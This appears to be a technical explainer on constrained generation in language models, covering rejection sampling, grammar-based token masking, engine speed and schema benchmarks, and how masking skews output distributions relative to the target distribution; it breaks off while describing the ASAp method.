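# Constrained generation: how a language model is steered toward valid outputs, and how well the steering holds

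## What does it mean to constrain what a model generates?

Constrained generation is a family of methods that change how a language model chooses its words, so that the finished text satisfies a rule set in advance. The rule may concern form, such as requiring valid JSON (a plain-text format in which programs exchange data) or a query that a database can parse. It may also concern meaning, such as requiring that code type-check or that a reply not be abusive. These methods are needed mostly when software reads what a model writes. A person who asks for a date can understand "the Monday after next", but a booking system that expects a date in a fixed format cannot.

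A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*). The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the output so far, which is called the prefix. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end token. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the picked tokens, so the model's next-token probabilities also define a probability distribution over complete outputs. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*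 (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) starts from that distribution.

The two basic ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling usually discards the least likely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Greedy decoding may not produce the most probable complete output, because a high-probability first token can lead to a series of low-probability ones.

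### A date that does not exist

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a constraint as the set of all complete outputs that satisfy a rule. An output is admissible only if it is in that set, so one that nearly satisfies the rule is still inadmissible.

Suppose an assistant must return a working day in the form YYYY-MM-DD, where a working day is any day from Monday to Friday, including public holidays. "2026-02-27" is valid. "2026-02-28" is a real date but falls on a Saturday. "2026-02-30" matches the format but isn't a real date, because February 2026 has 28 days.

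Suppose the model is writing the last example and, for simplicity, each character is one token. At "2026-02-", a valid date is still possible. At "2026-02-3", the text still fits the pattern and any digit would complete it, but no digit would produce a real date. The output can no longer be valid, although the error won't be visible until the next character. A prefix is completable if at least one continuation turns it into an admissible output, so "2026-02-2" is completable and "2026-02-3" is not.

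Judging a prefix as if it were finished code leads to the opposite mistake, because it rejects good code. In *ChopChop*, a system for constraining generated code, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of an expression that adds the number 1 to a text variable called myString. This is arguably a type error if the expression is finished, but it is fine as a prefix because the model may be about to write ".length", which would make the expression add 1 to the text's length, which is a number.

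The rule about digits and hyphens is a syntactic constraint, which concerns form, while the rule about the calendar is a semantic constraint, which concerns what the output means or does. Researchers draw this line in different places. Nagy and colleagues count type safety as semantic because it depends on the structure of the parsed program and no ordinary grammar can express it. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, reserve the word for qualities such as toxicity or politeness, which only a classifier that reads the whole sequence can judge because no single token is offensive by itself (their example is the snarky "he's got some attitude!"). The wider sense, which covers both, is more useful here, but the two kinds are checked very differently. A checker, meaning a program that applies exact rules, can determine whether a date exists,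 whereas assessing tone requires a learned judge, a trained model that scores the text and can err.

Constraints can also be hard or soft. An output that violates a hard constraint is worthless, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) studies constraints of this kind. A soft constraint, such as a preference for earlier dates, can be satisfied to varying degrees. Loula and colleagues handle both kinds by multiplying the model's probability for an output by a non-negative score. The score is either 0 or 1 for a hard constraint and can take values in between for a soft one.

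A checker is sound if it accepts only valid outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. For the working-day rule, a checker that tests only the pattern of digits is complete but not sound, because it accepts every working day but also accepts "2026-02-30". A checker that accepts only weekdays up to the 28th of the month is sound but not complete, because it rejects Tuesday, 31 March. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes how such checkers affect generation. If the checker accepts only a subset of the valid outputs, everything the model produces is valid, but some valid outputs are out of reach. If it accepts a superset, the model can produce every valid output, but also some invalid ones.

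Both properties are desirable and easy to achieve for the date rule, but they may not both be achievable for richer rules. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a prefix of a program still has an admissible completion, even when checking any single finished program is easy. Nagy and colleagues therefore settle for a complete check on prefixes in their type-safety application and test the finished program separately. The final test rejects bad programs, but an imperfect prefix check wastes work when it lets the model continue from a prefix that has no admissible completion.

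### The distribution one would like to sample

Satisfying a constraint is trivial if nothing else matters. A program that always prints "2026-03-02" never breaks the working-day rule. The point of using a language model is that its probabilities carry information about which answer fits the question, and a good method should keep that information. So the usual goal is the target distribution: the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the admissible ones and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Writing P(w) for the probability the model gives to output w, the formula is

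target(w) = P(w) / Z for admissible w, and 0 for every other w,

where Z is the sum of P over all admissible outputs. Z is also the chance that the unconstrained model happens to produce something admissible.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model for the next working day after Friday, 27 February 2026, and the model strongly tends to answer in full sentences.

| Output | Model's probability | Admissible? | Target probability |
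|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-03-02 | 0.012 | yes | 0.6 |
| 2026-02-27 | 0.006 | yes | 0.3 |
| 2026-03-03 | 0.002 | yes | 0.1 |
| 2026-02-30 | 0.080 | no, does not exist | 0 |
| 2026-02-28 | 0.050 | no, a Saturday | 0 |
| full sentences and the rest | 0.850 | no, wrong form | 0 |

Here Z is 0.02. The first answer is twice as probable as the second both before and after the constraint. According to Lipkin and colleagues, preserving relative probabilities is what distinguishes proper conditioning from merely getting valid output from the model.

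The table also shows that an output can satisfy the stated rule without doing the real task. Only the first of the three admissible answers is correct. The other two are working days that do not answer the question, yet together they hold 40% of the target distribution. In *SoK*, a review of language-driven control of telecom networks, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the outputs an interface permits from those acceptable for the task. An answer can match its schema (the formal description of what fields it must have) and still exceed a quota that several services share. The gap is also large in ordinary data extraction. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best of them got 83.0% of the values right when the source was text and 23.7% when it was audio.

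Rejection sampling draws from the target distribution without computing Z. Computing Z directly would mean scoring every possible output and adding up the probabilities of the admissible ones, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Rejection sampling instead generates a complete output from the unconstrained model, keeps it if it is admissible, and otherwise discards it and starts again. The method is exact because each attempt yields a given admissible output w with probability P(w) and some admissible output with probability Z, so w appears among the accepted outputs with frequency P(w)/Z.

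Generating outputs until one is valid can take many attempts. Let Z be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and N the average number of attempts needed. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − Z, after which an average of N more are needed, so N = 1 + (1 − Z)N, which gives N = 1/Z. With Z at 0.02, it takes an average of 50 complete generations to get one valid date. Some runs take much longer: the chance of having no valid date is about 36% after 50 attempts and still about 5% after 150. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes, there is no guarantee on how many rejections come before the first success.

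Whether this matters depends on Z, which varies widely between real tasks. Rejection sampling is sensible only when the model is already good at the format. Parys and colleagues measured how many draws it needed with open models of modest size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed about two draws per valid SQL query, which many users would accept. The same model needed an average of 793 draws to collect 100 different valid molecules of a prescribed chemical class, written as text. For XML files with certain required declarations, and no grammar in the prompt, 2,000 draws did not yield 100 valid files.

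### Where to intervene, and why asking is not enough

Developers can constrain a model's output at four points. The prompt can describe the rule. Training can shift the model's probabilities toward admissible outputs before the model is used. During decoding, a program can intervene after the model computes its probabilities and before a token is chosen. The simplest way is masking, which sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Finally, a checker can inspect the finished text and reject it, as in rejection sampling. Many systems combine several of these methods. Prompting and training both raise Z, the probability that the model produces an admissible output without further constraints, which reduces the computation needed in the later stages.

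A prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities, often by a lot, but it cannot guarantee valid output. A standard model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so tokens that break the rule become unlikely but remain possible. Over a long output, the small chances of an error at each step add up. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, does not guarantee valid output either, because the most probable token may break the rule.

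Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, measured how often recent models return invalid output when the schema is stated only in the prompt. He ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on questions from two public datasets, and checked each reply with Pydantic, a Python library that tests data against declared types and limits. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's rate is partly an artefact of strict parsing, because it habitually wrapped its JSON in Markdown code marks that the parser rejects. If replies whose only fault was the wrapping are counted as valid, 44.2% of Haiku's attempts still fail, mostly because some text field was too long. These rates come from one set of schemas and a fixed batch of questions, so they are not a ranking of models.

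In one failure from the better end of the range, the prompt required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address. The name influenced the output more than the rule did.

Like most production systems, Verma's pipeline sent the error message back to the model after a failure and allowed up to three more tries. With that loop, 948 of 973 runs finished. This resembles rejection sampling, but the error message changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities, so the accepted outputs no longer follow the original target distribution. That doesn't matter when an application needs only one usable answer. Under greedy decoding, the error message is necessary because the same prompt would in principle produce the same mistake. The other 25 runs never finished; 24 of them were Haiku's, and each of those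 ended on a field that exceeded its length limit.

Model vendors promise valid output only when they intervene during decoding. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* warns that even careful prompting can produce malformed JSON or missing fields, and attributes its guarantee to constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* makes a similar promise, except when the model refuses a request for safety reasons or the output is cut off at its length limit. These guarantees cover only what the schema specifies. OpenAI's own example extracts a calendar event from a sentence about a science fair on Friday. Its schema requires only that the date be a string, so "Friday" and the nonexistent date "2026-02-30" would both satisfy it.

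## How does masking tokens guarantee a well-formed output?

The constrained decoding that vendors offer changes a single step of generation and leaves the model itself alone. The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Masking comes in between the two. A program sets the logit of every token that would make the prefix uncompletable to minus infinity, so the formula gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero and spreads the whole probability over the rest. Writing p(t | x) for the model's probability of token t after prefix x, the masked probability is

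q(t | x) = p(t | x) / F(x) if x followed by t is completable, and 0 otherwise,

where F(x) is the sum of p(t | x) over the tokens that the mask keeps. This sum is the feasible mass, the probability that the model had already given to permitted tokens.

Suppose a model has written "2026-02-" and gives the next token a probability of 0.5 for "3", 0.3 for "2", 0.1 for "0", 0.05 for "1" and 0.05 for everything else. A mask for the working-day rule keeps only "2", "0" and "1". Their total probability, the feasible mass, is 0.45, and dividing by it raises their probabilities to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. A mask that enforces only the pattern of digits would also keep "3", and the model would write a date that doesn't exist about half the time.

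The end token needs its own rule. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a formal treatment of masking with grammars, permits it only when the text so far is already a complete, valid output, so the model cannot stop at "2026-02-2".

The guarantee follows by induction. The empty prefix is completable if at least one admissible output exists, and every token that the mask keeps leaves the prefix completable. If the vocabulary can spell any text, an unfinished completable prefix always has at least one permitted next token. So generation never gets stuck, and if it reaches the end token, the output is admissible. This holds regardless of the model's quality, so even a model with random weights would write valid JSON if it reached the end token. The guarantee doesn't cover which valid output appears, and masking skews that choice.

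### Computing the mask

The hard part is deciding, in the few milliseconds between tokens, which of 100,000 or more possible tokens can come next and still allow the output to be completed validly.

This is easiest when the constraint is a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. A program can convert any regular expression into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The automaton for YYYY-MM-DD has eleven states, one for each number of characters written so far, from zero to ten. A token is valid in a state if its characters trace a path along the arrows and the end is still reachable from where the path stops. After "2026-", the token "02-" is valid but "2-" is not, because the month needs two digits.

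Since the number of states is fixed, a program can test every token in every state once, before generation starts, and store the results in a table. During generation, it looks up the mask for the current state. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes this indexing method, which the open-source library Outlines uses.

An automaton can also enforce some rules of meaning. For example, one that lists all 261 working days of 2026 would block "2026-02-3", because no date in February starts that way. But no finite automaton can match brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to count the open brackets with a fixed number of states. JSON, SQL and programming languages all allow nesting, so their syntax is usually defined by a context-free grammar, a set of rules that build larger pieces out of smaller ones, including pieces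 of the same kind. A JSON list, for instance, may contain other lists.

Checking text against such a grammar usually takes two programs. A lexer groups characters into terminals, the grammar's basic symbols, such as numbers, names and brackets. A parser then reads the terminals and keeps a stack, which lists everything still open, with the most recent item on top.

After `{"days": [1, 2`, the parser's stack holds an open object with an open list above it. The token `]` is valid and `}` is not. The token `]}` is also valid, because it closes the list and then the object. After `[[1, 2`, the top of the stack is again an open list, but `]}` is invalid. Tokens like this are called context-dependent because their validity depends on what is deeper in the stack, which can grow without limit. A table with one row for each possible top of the stack can't determine whether they are valid, so most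 engines run the parser on them during generation.

### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

The grammar is written in terminals but the model generates tokens, and their boundaries often fall in different places. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for operations on bit strings. The expression "(bvand s t)" applies the operator bvand to the inputs s and t.

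Suppose the model writes "(", then "b", then "v". The opening parenthesis is a complete terminal, so the parser moves forward one state. It stays in that state through "b" and "v", because "bv" is only part of a terminal. The lexer's buffer now holds "bv", and only three operators in the grammar begin that way, bvand, bvlshr and bvor. The next token can therefore start with "a", "l" or "o", but not "x". An exact mask needs the lexer's state as well as the parser's, because the parser's state indicates only that an operator comes next, which doesn't rule out "x".

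A token can also cover parts of several terminals. Li, Rahili and Zhao generated scripts for a video game, in which the text "NewTalent({" contains the single token "({". The parenthesis ends one segment of the code and the brace begins the next. A checker that looks only at the start of a token may accept one whose later characters are invalid, a fault they find in an earlier system. They fix this with token healing, in which the program removes the token that spans two segments, passes the parser only the part that fits the first, and requires the next token to begin with those same characters. The model can then choose "({" again, with the brace now checked against the rule for the next segment, or pick another token that starts with a parenthesis.

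They also had to decide where a segment ends. A pattern for whole numbers matches "1", "12" and "123", so a match doesn't show that the number is complete, and a model trained on complete programs almost never produces an end token in the middle of one. Their parser therefore adds the character that must come next, such as a closing parenthesis, to the pattern for the number, and the model ends the number by writing that character.

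Mistakes in this alignment have broken published engines. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, tested earlier implementations and found some that masked valid tokens and some that never finished preprocessing simple grammars. Their own engine, GreatGramma, works out in advance which sequences of terminals each token could produce. Its lexer assumes that every Unicode character sits inside one token, but some tokenizers split a character across several. Yongmin Li, Yihong Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, reused that lexer and traced some of their few wrong rejections to this assumption.

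### How engines cut the cost

Running the parser on every token at every step is very slow. For a common type of parser, the worst-case time grows with the size of the vocabulary times the cube of the output's length, according to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026). Current engines avoid most of this work in different ways.

For each position in the grammar, XGrammar sorts the vocabulary in advance into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens whose validity depends on context. It runs the parser only on the last group. The engine llguidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch, so if "x" is invalid, it can reject every token starting with "x" at once.

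SynCode considers only the first two terminals that a token would produce. This avoids the parser runs but lets some invalid tokens through, so SynCode loses the strict guarantee. *Gram2Token* (2026) moves the work to the GPU, the processor that runs the model. It groups tokens that behave identically under the rules and stores the decisions in lookup tables.

PSC, a method by Yongmin Li and colleagues, precomputes the most. It derives the exact condition that the stack must meet for each token, then merges these conditions into one automaton. At each step, the automaton reads the stack once and returns a finished mask, so vocabulary size no longer affects the speed. Li and colleagues timed several engines on one processor thread, using Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The figures below are the average microseconds per mask.

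| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 324,664 | 26,258 |
| GreatGramma | 21,403 | 20,955 | 8,556 |
| llguidance | 1,352 | 826 | 73 |
| PSC | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured about 15,000 microseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without constraints. At 73 microseconds, llguidance would add about 0.5% to that time for JSON, and it would add about 9% for Java. XGrammar would more than double the time per token for JSON.

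Computing the mask also doesn't have to slow generation much. NVIDIA's *Combining Guided Decoding and Speculative Decoding* describes the usual arrangement, in which the CPU computes the mask while the GPU computes the model's scores, and the program applies the mask just before picking a token. The mask adds no delay as long as it is ready before the scores. That is harder with small models, which finish sooner, and with many requests in one batch, since each needs its own mask.

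XGrammar's poor showing is hard to reconcile with other results. In *XGrammar-2*, Linzhang Li, Yixin Dong and colleagues (2026) present its successor and report that even the old version adds little time per token. In their test, llguidance looks slow, taking more than 1,000 microseconds per token for one tool-calling format and about 250 for another. The workloads may explain part of the reversal. Yongmin Li and colleagues translated their programming-language grammars into XGrammar's notation by hand, while the XGrammar-2 team tested the tool-calling formats its engine was built for. Each team found its own system the fastest, so a developer choosing between engines would do better to time them on their own schemas.

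PSC generates quickly, but it must first preprocess the grammar. This took about 28 seconds for an average JSON schema with Llama 3's vocabulary. For SQL, it took 78 minutes and 255 gibibytes of memory. A company that serves one grammar to many users can preprocess it once. PSC makes little sense for an agent (a model that calls outside programs, or tools, to carry out a task) if every request brings a different set of tools and therefore a different grammar.

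XGrammar-2 is designed for that case. In one experiment, each of 100 requests drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but 95.6% of the component structures were reusable. The engine therefore caches the components and builds most masks only when generation needs them. Compiling a grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the old XGrammar. On a large collection of JSON schemas, Linzhang Li and colleagues cut preprocessing from about five seconds to five milliseconds, but the time per mask rose from 46 to 126 microseconds. In complete tool-calling runs, the total delay stayed within 6% of unconstrained generation.

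Constraints can also speed up generation. When a schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required field, an engine can append that text without running the model for each token. Guidance, a framework from the same project as llguidance, does this. In Geng and colleagues' test on function-call schemas, it took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model. Outlines and the grammar module of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, took about 30.

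### From schema to grammar

Developers usually write a JSON schema, which the engine translates into a grammar. JSON Schema has dozens of keywords for rules such as the length of a list or the pattern of a string. An engine that doesn't support a keyword can either reject the schema or ignore the rule.

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, from short function signatures to configuration files with hundreds of fields. They measured how many schemas each engine accepted without an error and how many then led to a valid document. The open-source engines all ran the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with one attempt per schema and a 40-second limit each for compiling and generating. OpenAI's service used its own model, so its row isn't strictly comparable. Each cell gives the percentage of schemas accepted, then the percentage that led to valid output.

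| Engine | Function signatures | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |

On the largest schemas, Outlines did worse than unconstrained generation, mainly because it timed out. OpenAI accepted few of the larger schemas, but its output conformed to nearly all of those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more schemas than the other open-source tools but enforced them less strictly.

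The official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features, shows the same difference. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories but let invalid documents through in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and let invalid documents through in just one. Geng and colleagues accept that leniency can be a legitimate strategy if the engine's makers are open about it, since the model may follow the rule unaided. Still, an error message is easier to deal with than a rule that the engine silently ignores.

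These figures date from early 2025, and Guidance, which came out best, belongs to the project that hosts the benchmark. In a newer test, Yongmin Li and colleagues translated a collection of schemas into grammars beforehand and kept only those whose grammar correctly separated sample documents into valid and invalid. They drew 1,000 of these schemas at random and fed their sample documents to the engines. With Llama 3's vocabulary, XGrammar handled 100.0% correctly, llguidance 99.9% and PSC 99.6%. So engines enforce a correct JSON grammar almost perfectly, and the earlier failures probably came more from turning schemas into grammars, or from time limits, than from masking. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the developers' announcement, credits the original XGrammar with "100% structural correctness", which is believable for the grammar but much less so for every schema a user might supply.

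Programming languages remain harder. In the same test, llguidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex, and an engine called Formatron wrongly rejected about a third of the SQL files, apparently because it could not handle renamed columns.

### Where the guarantee stops

The output is guaranteed to satisfy the schema if three conditions hold. The engine's grammar must permit nothing that the schema forbids, the mask must keep only tokens that leave the prefix completable, and generation must reach the end token.

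A failure of the second condition can lead to a dead end. Suppose an engine checks only the digit pattern while the model writes, and checks whether the date exists only at the last character. It lets "2026-02-3" through and then finds that none of the ten digits completes a real date. The feasible mass is zero, so there is nothing left to rescale, and the program has to back up, start again or report an error. Engines for context-free grammars usually exclude this case by assumption. Yongmin Li and colleagues, for instance, assume that whenever the parser can accept what it has read so far, some further text will complete the output. A sensible grammar meets this assumption, but one with a rule that requires a symbol no text can produce would not.

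The third condition fails more often in practice. A completable prefix can be extended to a valid output, but doing so may take many more tokens, and every service limits output length. If the limit falls in the middle of a string, the result isn't JSON. Under masking, a model can also produce spaces and line breaks forever, because JSON permits any number of them between elements. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment that Simon Willison quoted on his blog after the feature's launch in 2024, called such failures "rarer but more catastrophic". The model never closes the object, so the user waits perhaps a minute for the output to reach the length limit and pays for every token. A grammar that allows at most one space between elements would prevent endless whitespace, but not an endless string.

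By design, a refusal does not have to follow the schema. In the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the refusal appears in a separate field and the response's stop reason is the ordinary one, so a program that checks only the stop reason would miss the refusal.

The guarantee also depends on which feature a developer switches on. OpenAI still offers an older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but ignores the schema. Enforcing the schema makes a large difference to a weak model's accuracy. Yongmin Li and colleagues gave a 270-million-parameter Gemma model 99 extraction tasks and counted exact matches. The model got 28% right without constraints, 29% with a mask for JSON in general, and 57% with a mask for the particular schema. Anthropic has separate settings for the format of Claude's replies and for the inputs Claude passes to tools, so a developer who needs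 both guarantees must turn on both.

Providers' promises sound broader than their lists of supported features. Anthropic describes its structured outputs as "always valid", with no retries needed for schema violations, but says the schema is subject to limitations. OpenAI's guide also excludes some JSON Schema features because of performance or technical difficulty. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives specific restrictions for Claude. Every object must forbid fields that the schema doesn't name, and the service doesn't support limits on numbers or string length. In Verma's test, masking with these restrictions would have prevented Claude Haiku 4.5's stray Markdown marks, but its overlong fields would still have needed a check after generation.

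## Why does masking favour the wrong valid outputs, and how does looking ahead correct it?

Masking guarantees that outputs are valid, but not that they follow the target distribution. A mask removes a token only when no valid completion remains. If the only valid completion left is very unlikely, the token still keeps its full probability, and the model may then have to write something it would almost never have written without the mask.

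Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, illustrate this with a tiny grammar that permits 00000 and every five-bit string starting with 1, 17 valid outputs in all. Özgü and colleagues simplify the example by assuming the model writes exactly five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each of the 32 possible strings then has a probability of 1/32. The valid strings have a total probability of Z = 17/32, so the target distribution gives each of them (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

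Masking instead produces 00000 half the time. At the first step, both 0 and 1 can still lead to a valid output, so the mask keeps both and the model picks each half the time. After a 1, every continuation is valid and the mask removes nothing. After a 0, the only valid output is 00000, so the mask removes 1 at each of the next four steps and raises the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1.

| Output | Model | Target | Masking |
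|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| each of the 15 other strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The reason is that masking divides each token's probability by the feasible mass at that step. Over a whole output w of n tokens, this gives

masked(w) = P(w) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ).

For 00000, the feasible masses are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, so masking gives 00000 a probability of (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. The target distribution divides every P(w) by the same number, Z, which preserves the ratios between outputs. Masking divides each P(w) by the product of the feasible masses along its path. That product is smallest where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens, so masking favours those outputs.

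In Park and colleagues' original version, the prompt asked for a binary string that ends with a 1. Mixtral 8x7B did this about 90% of the time without constraints. With a mask for the five-bit grammar, only 30% of its strings ended with a 1, because so many of them were 00000.

The same thing happens in code completion. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model finishing a line that should compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to matrix_rank, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, and 0.20% to matrix_power, which does something else. Under the target distribution, the replacement would be about 96 times as likely as matrix_power. Under masking, matrix_power came first with 57.70%, and the replacement got 20.12%. The mask allows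 the token "matrix" because several existing functions begin with it. Once the model has written "matrix_", the mask removes "rank", which held 99.59% of the probability at that point, and rescaling moves most of that probability to "power".

### Weighting each token by its future validity

The correction follows from the definition of the target distribution. Let Φ(x), the future validity of a prefix x, be the probability that the model ends in an admissible output if it continues from x without constraints. The model writes x with probability P(x) and then finishes validly with probability Φ(x), so the admissible outputs that begin with x have total probability P(x)Φ(x). Their share of the target distribution is P(x)Φ(x) / Z.

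The chance that token t comes next is the share of outputs that begin with x followed by t, divided by the share that begin with x. Z cancels, and P(xt) is P(x) times p(t | x), which leaves

target(t | x) = p(t | x) × Φ(xt) / Φ(x).

Φ(x) is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales their probabilities. Exact lookahead therefore samples from the target distribution by multiplying each token's probability by the future validity it would lead to, then rescaling. The formula holds for any constraint, even one that only a learned judge can check.

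In the five-bit example, a first 0 leads to a valid output only if four more zeros follow, so its future validity is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. After a first 1, every continuation is valid, so its future validity is 1. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 gives 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to the target probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. The later steps need no correction.

Masking treats every permitted token as if its future validity were 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a masked step is exact only if all the permitted tokens have the same future validity, because the common factor then cancels out. The feasible mass does not show whether this condition holds. It is 1 at the first bit, even though one of the two tokens has a future validity of only 1/16.

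### How large the skew can be

Nie and colleagues measure the skew by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. In the five-bit example, it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

The distance between the masked and target distributions can never exceed 1 − Z. Both divide P(w) by a number no greater than 1, so each gives every admissible output at least the probability P(w), and the two overlap by at least Z. GPT-5.6 Sol broke its schema in 3.5% of attempts in Verma's test, so an exact mask for the same rules could misplace at most 3.5% of the probability on average. For a model that fails half the time, the limit is 50%. A prompt that explains the format well helps even when a mask already guarantees validity, because it raises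 Z.

At the other extreme, Nie and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 for balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. The distance between the masked output distribution and the target was 0.996, so the two had almost no overlap. Without constraints, the model would have written a valid string only about once in ten million attempts, and most developers would change the prompt before accepting a rate that low. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid documents, and it was small for simple regular expressions.

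In a version of the bracket task with a toy model, the skew favoured longer, more deeply nested strings. Masked strings averaged 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under the target distribution. An opening bracket is usually permitted, but it makes a valid ending less likely because the model must later close it. Masking doesn't account for this, so the model opens too many brackets.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, does not correct the skew. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them so that the output follows the large model's distribution. If a mask has altered that distribution, speculative decoding reproduces the altered version. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and grammar.

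### Why future validity is hard to compute

Φ(x), like Z, is hard to compute because there are too many possible texts to add up. Programs often compute such sums by calculating subtotals once and reusing them. That works if the model assigns the same probabilities to whatever follows two prefixes in the same grammatical state. But in a neural language model, every probability depends on the entire text so far, so a subtotal computed for one prefix is wrong for another. Park and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle.

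The grammar is a second obstacle. Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. This is true even if the model ignores context. Suppose a model picks each symbol uniformly at random. The future validity of a first symbol is then the fraction of strings starting with it that are valid. A program that could compute this fraction for each symbol could also count the grammar's strings of a given length, which is one of those hard problems.

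Exact lookahead is still possible when there are few enough valid outputs to list. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid documents and reduced the distance to zero, apart from rounding. For the working-day rule, a program could likewise have the model score all 261 working days of 2026 and draw from the target distribution directly. A schema with even one free-text field has too many valid outputs for this.

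Otherwise a program has to estimate. The obvious way is to let the model complete each candidate token several times and count the valid endings. Nie and colleagues compared this with cheaper estimates on the bracket task with the toy model:

| Estimate of future validity | Distance from target | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| feasible mass one step ahead, from the current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
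| feasible mass one step ahead, from fresh probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 trial completions per candidate | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| 8 trial completions per candidate | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| exact, computed in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

Trial completions nearly remove the skew, but 86 extra model runs for every token would make generation too slow to be practical. Looking one step ahead takes almost no extra computation, but it can make the skew worse. On three JSON formats, the one-step estimate slightly increased the distance, for example from 0.575 to 0.622, because the token that decided the outcome came later.

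Estimates must also be most accurate where future validity is lowest. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate at a step is within δ of the true value, the distance at that step is at most δ / (Φ̄ − δ), where Φ̄ is the average future validity of the permitted tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. If Φ̄ is 0.5 and the errors are at most 0.05, the distance is at most 0.11. If Φ̄ is 0.06, the same errors give a bound of 5, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1.

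Methods that grow several weighted partial outputs at once can correct the skew without an accurate estimate for every token. The methods below are all designed to obtain such an estimate with less computation.

### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues' method, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), starts as plain masking, with an estimated future validity of 1 for every permitted token. While the model writes, the program records how much probability the mask removes at each step. After the output is complete, the program works backwards from the last token and updates the estimate for each prefix. The new estimate is the average of the estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, with forbidden tokens counted as 0 and unexplored ones as 1.

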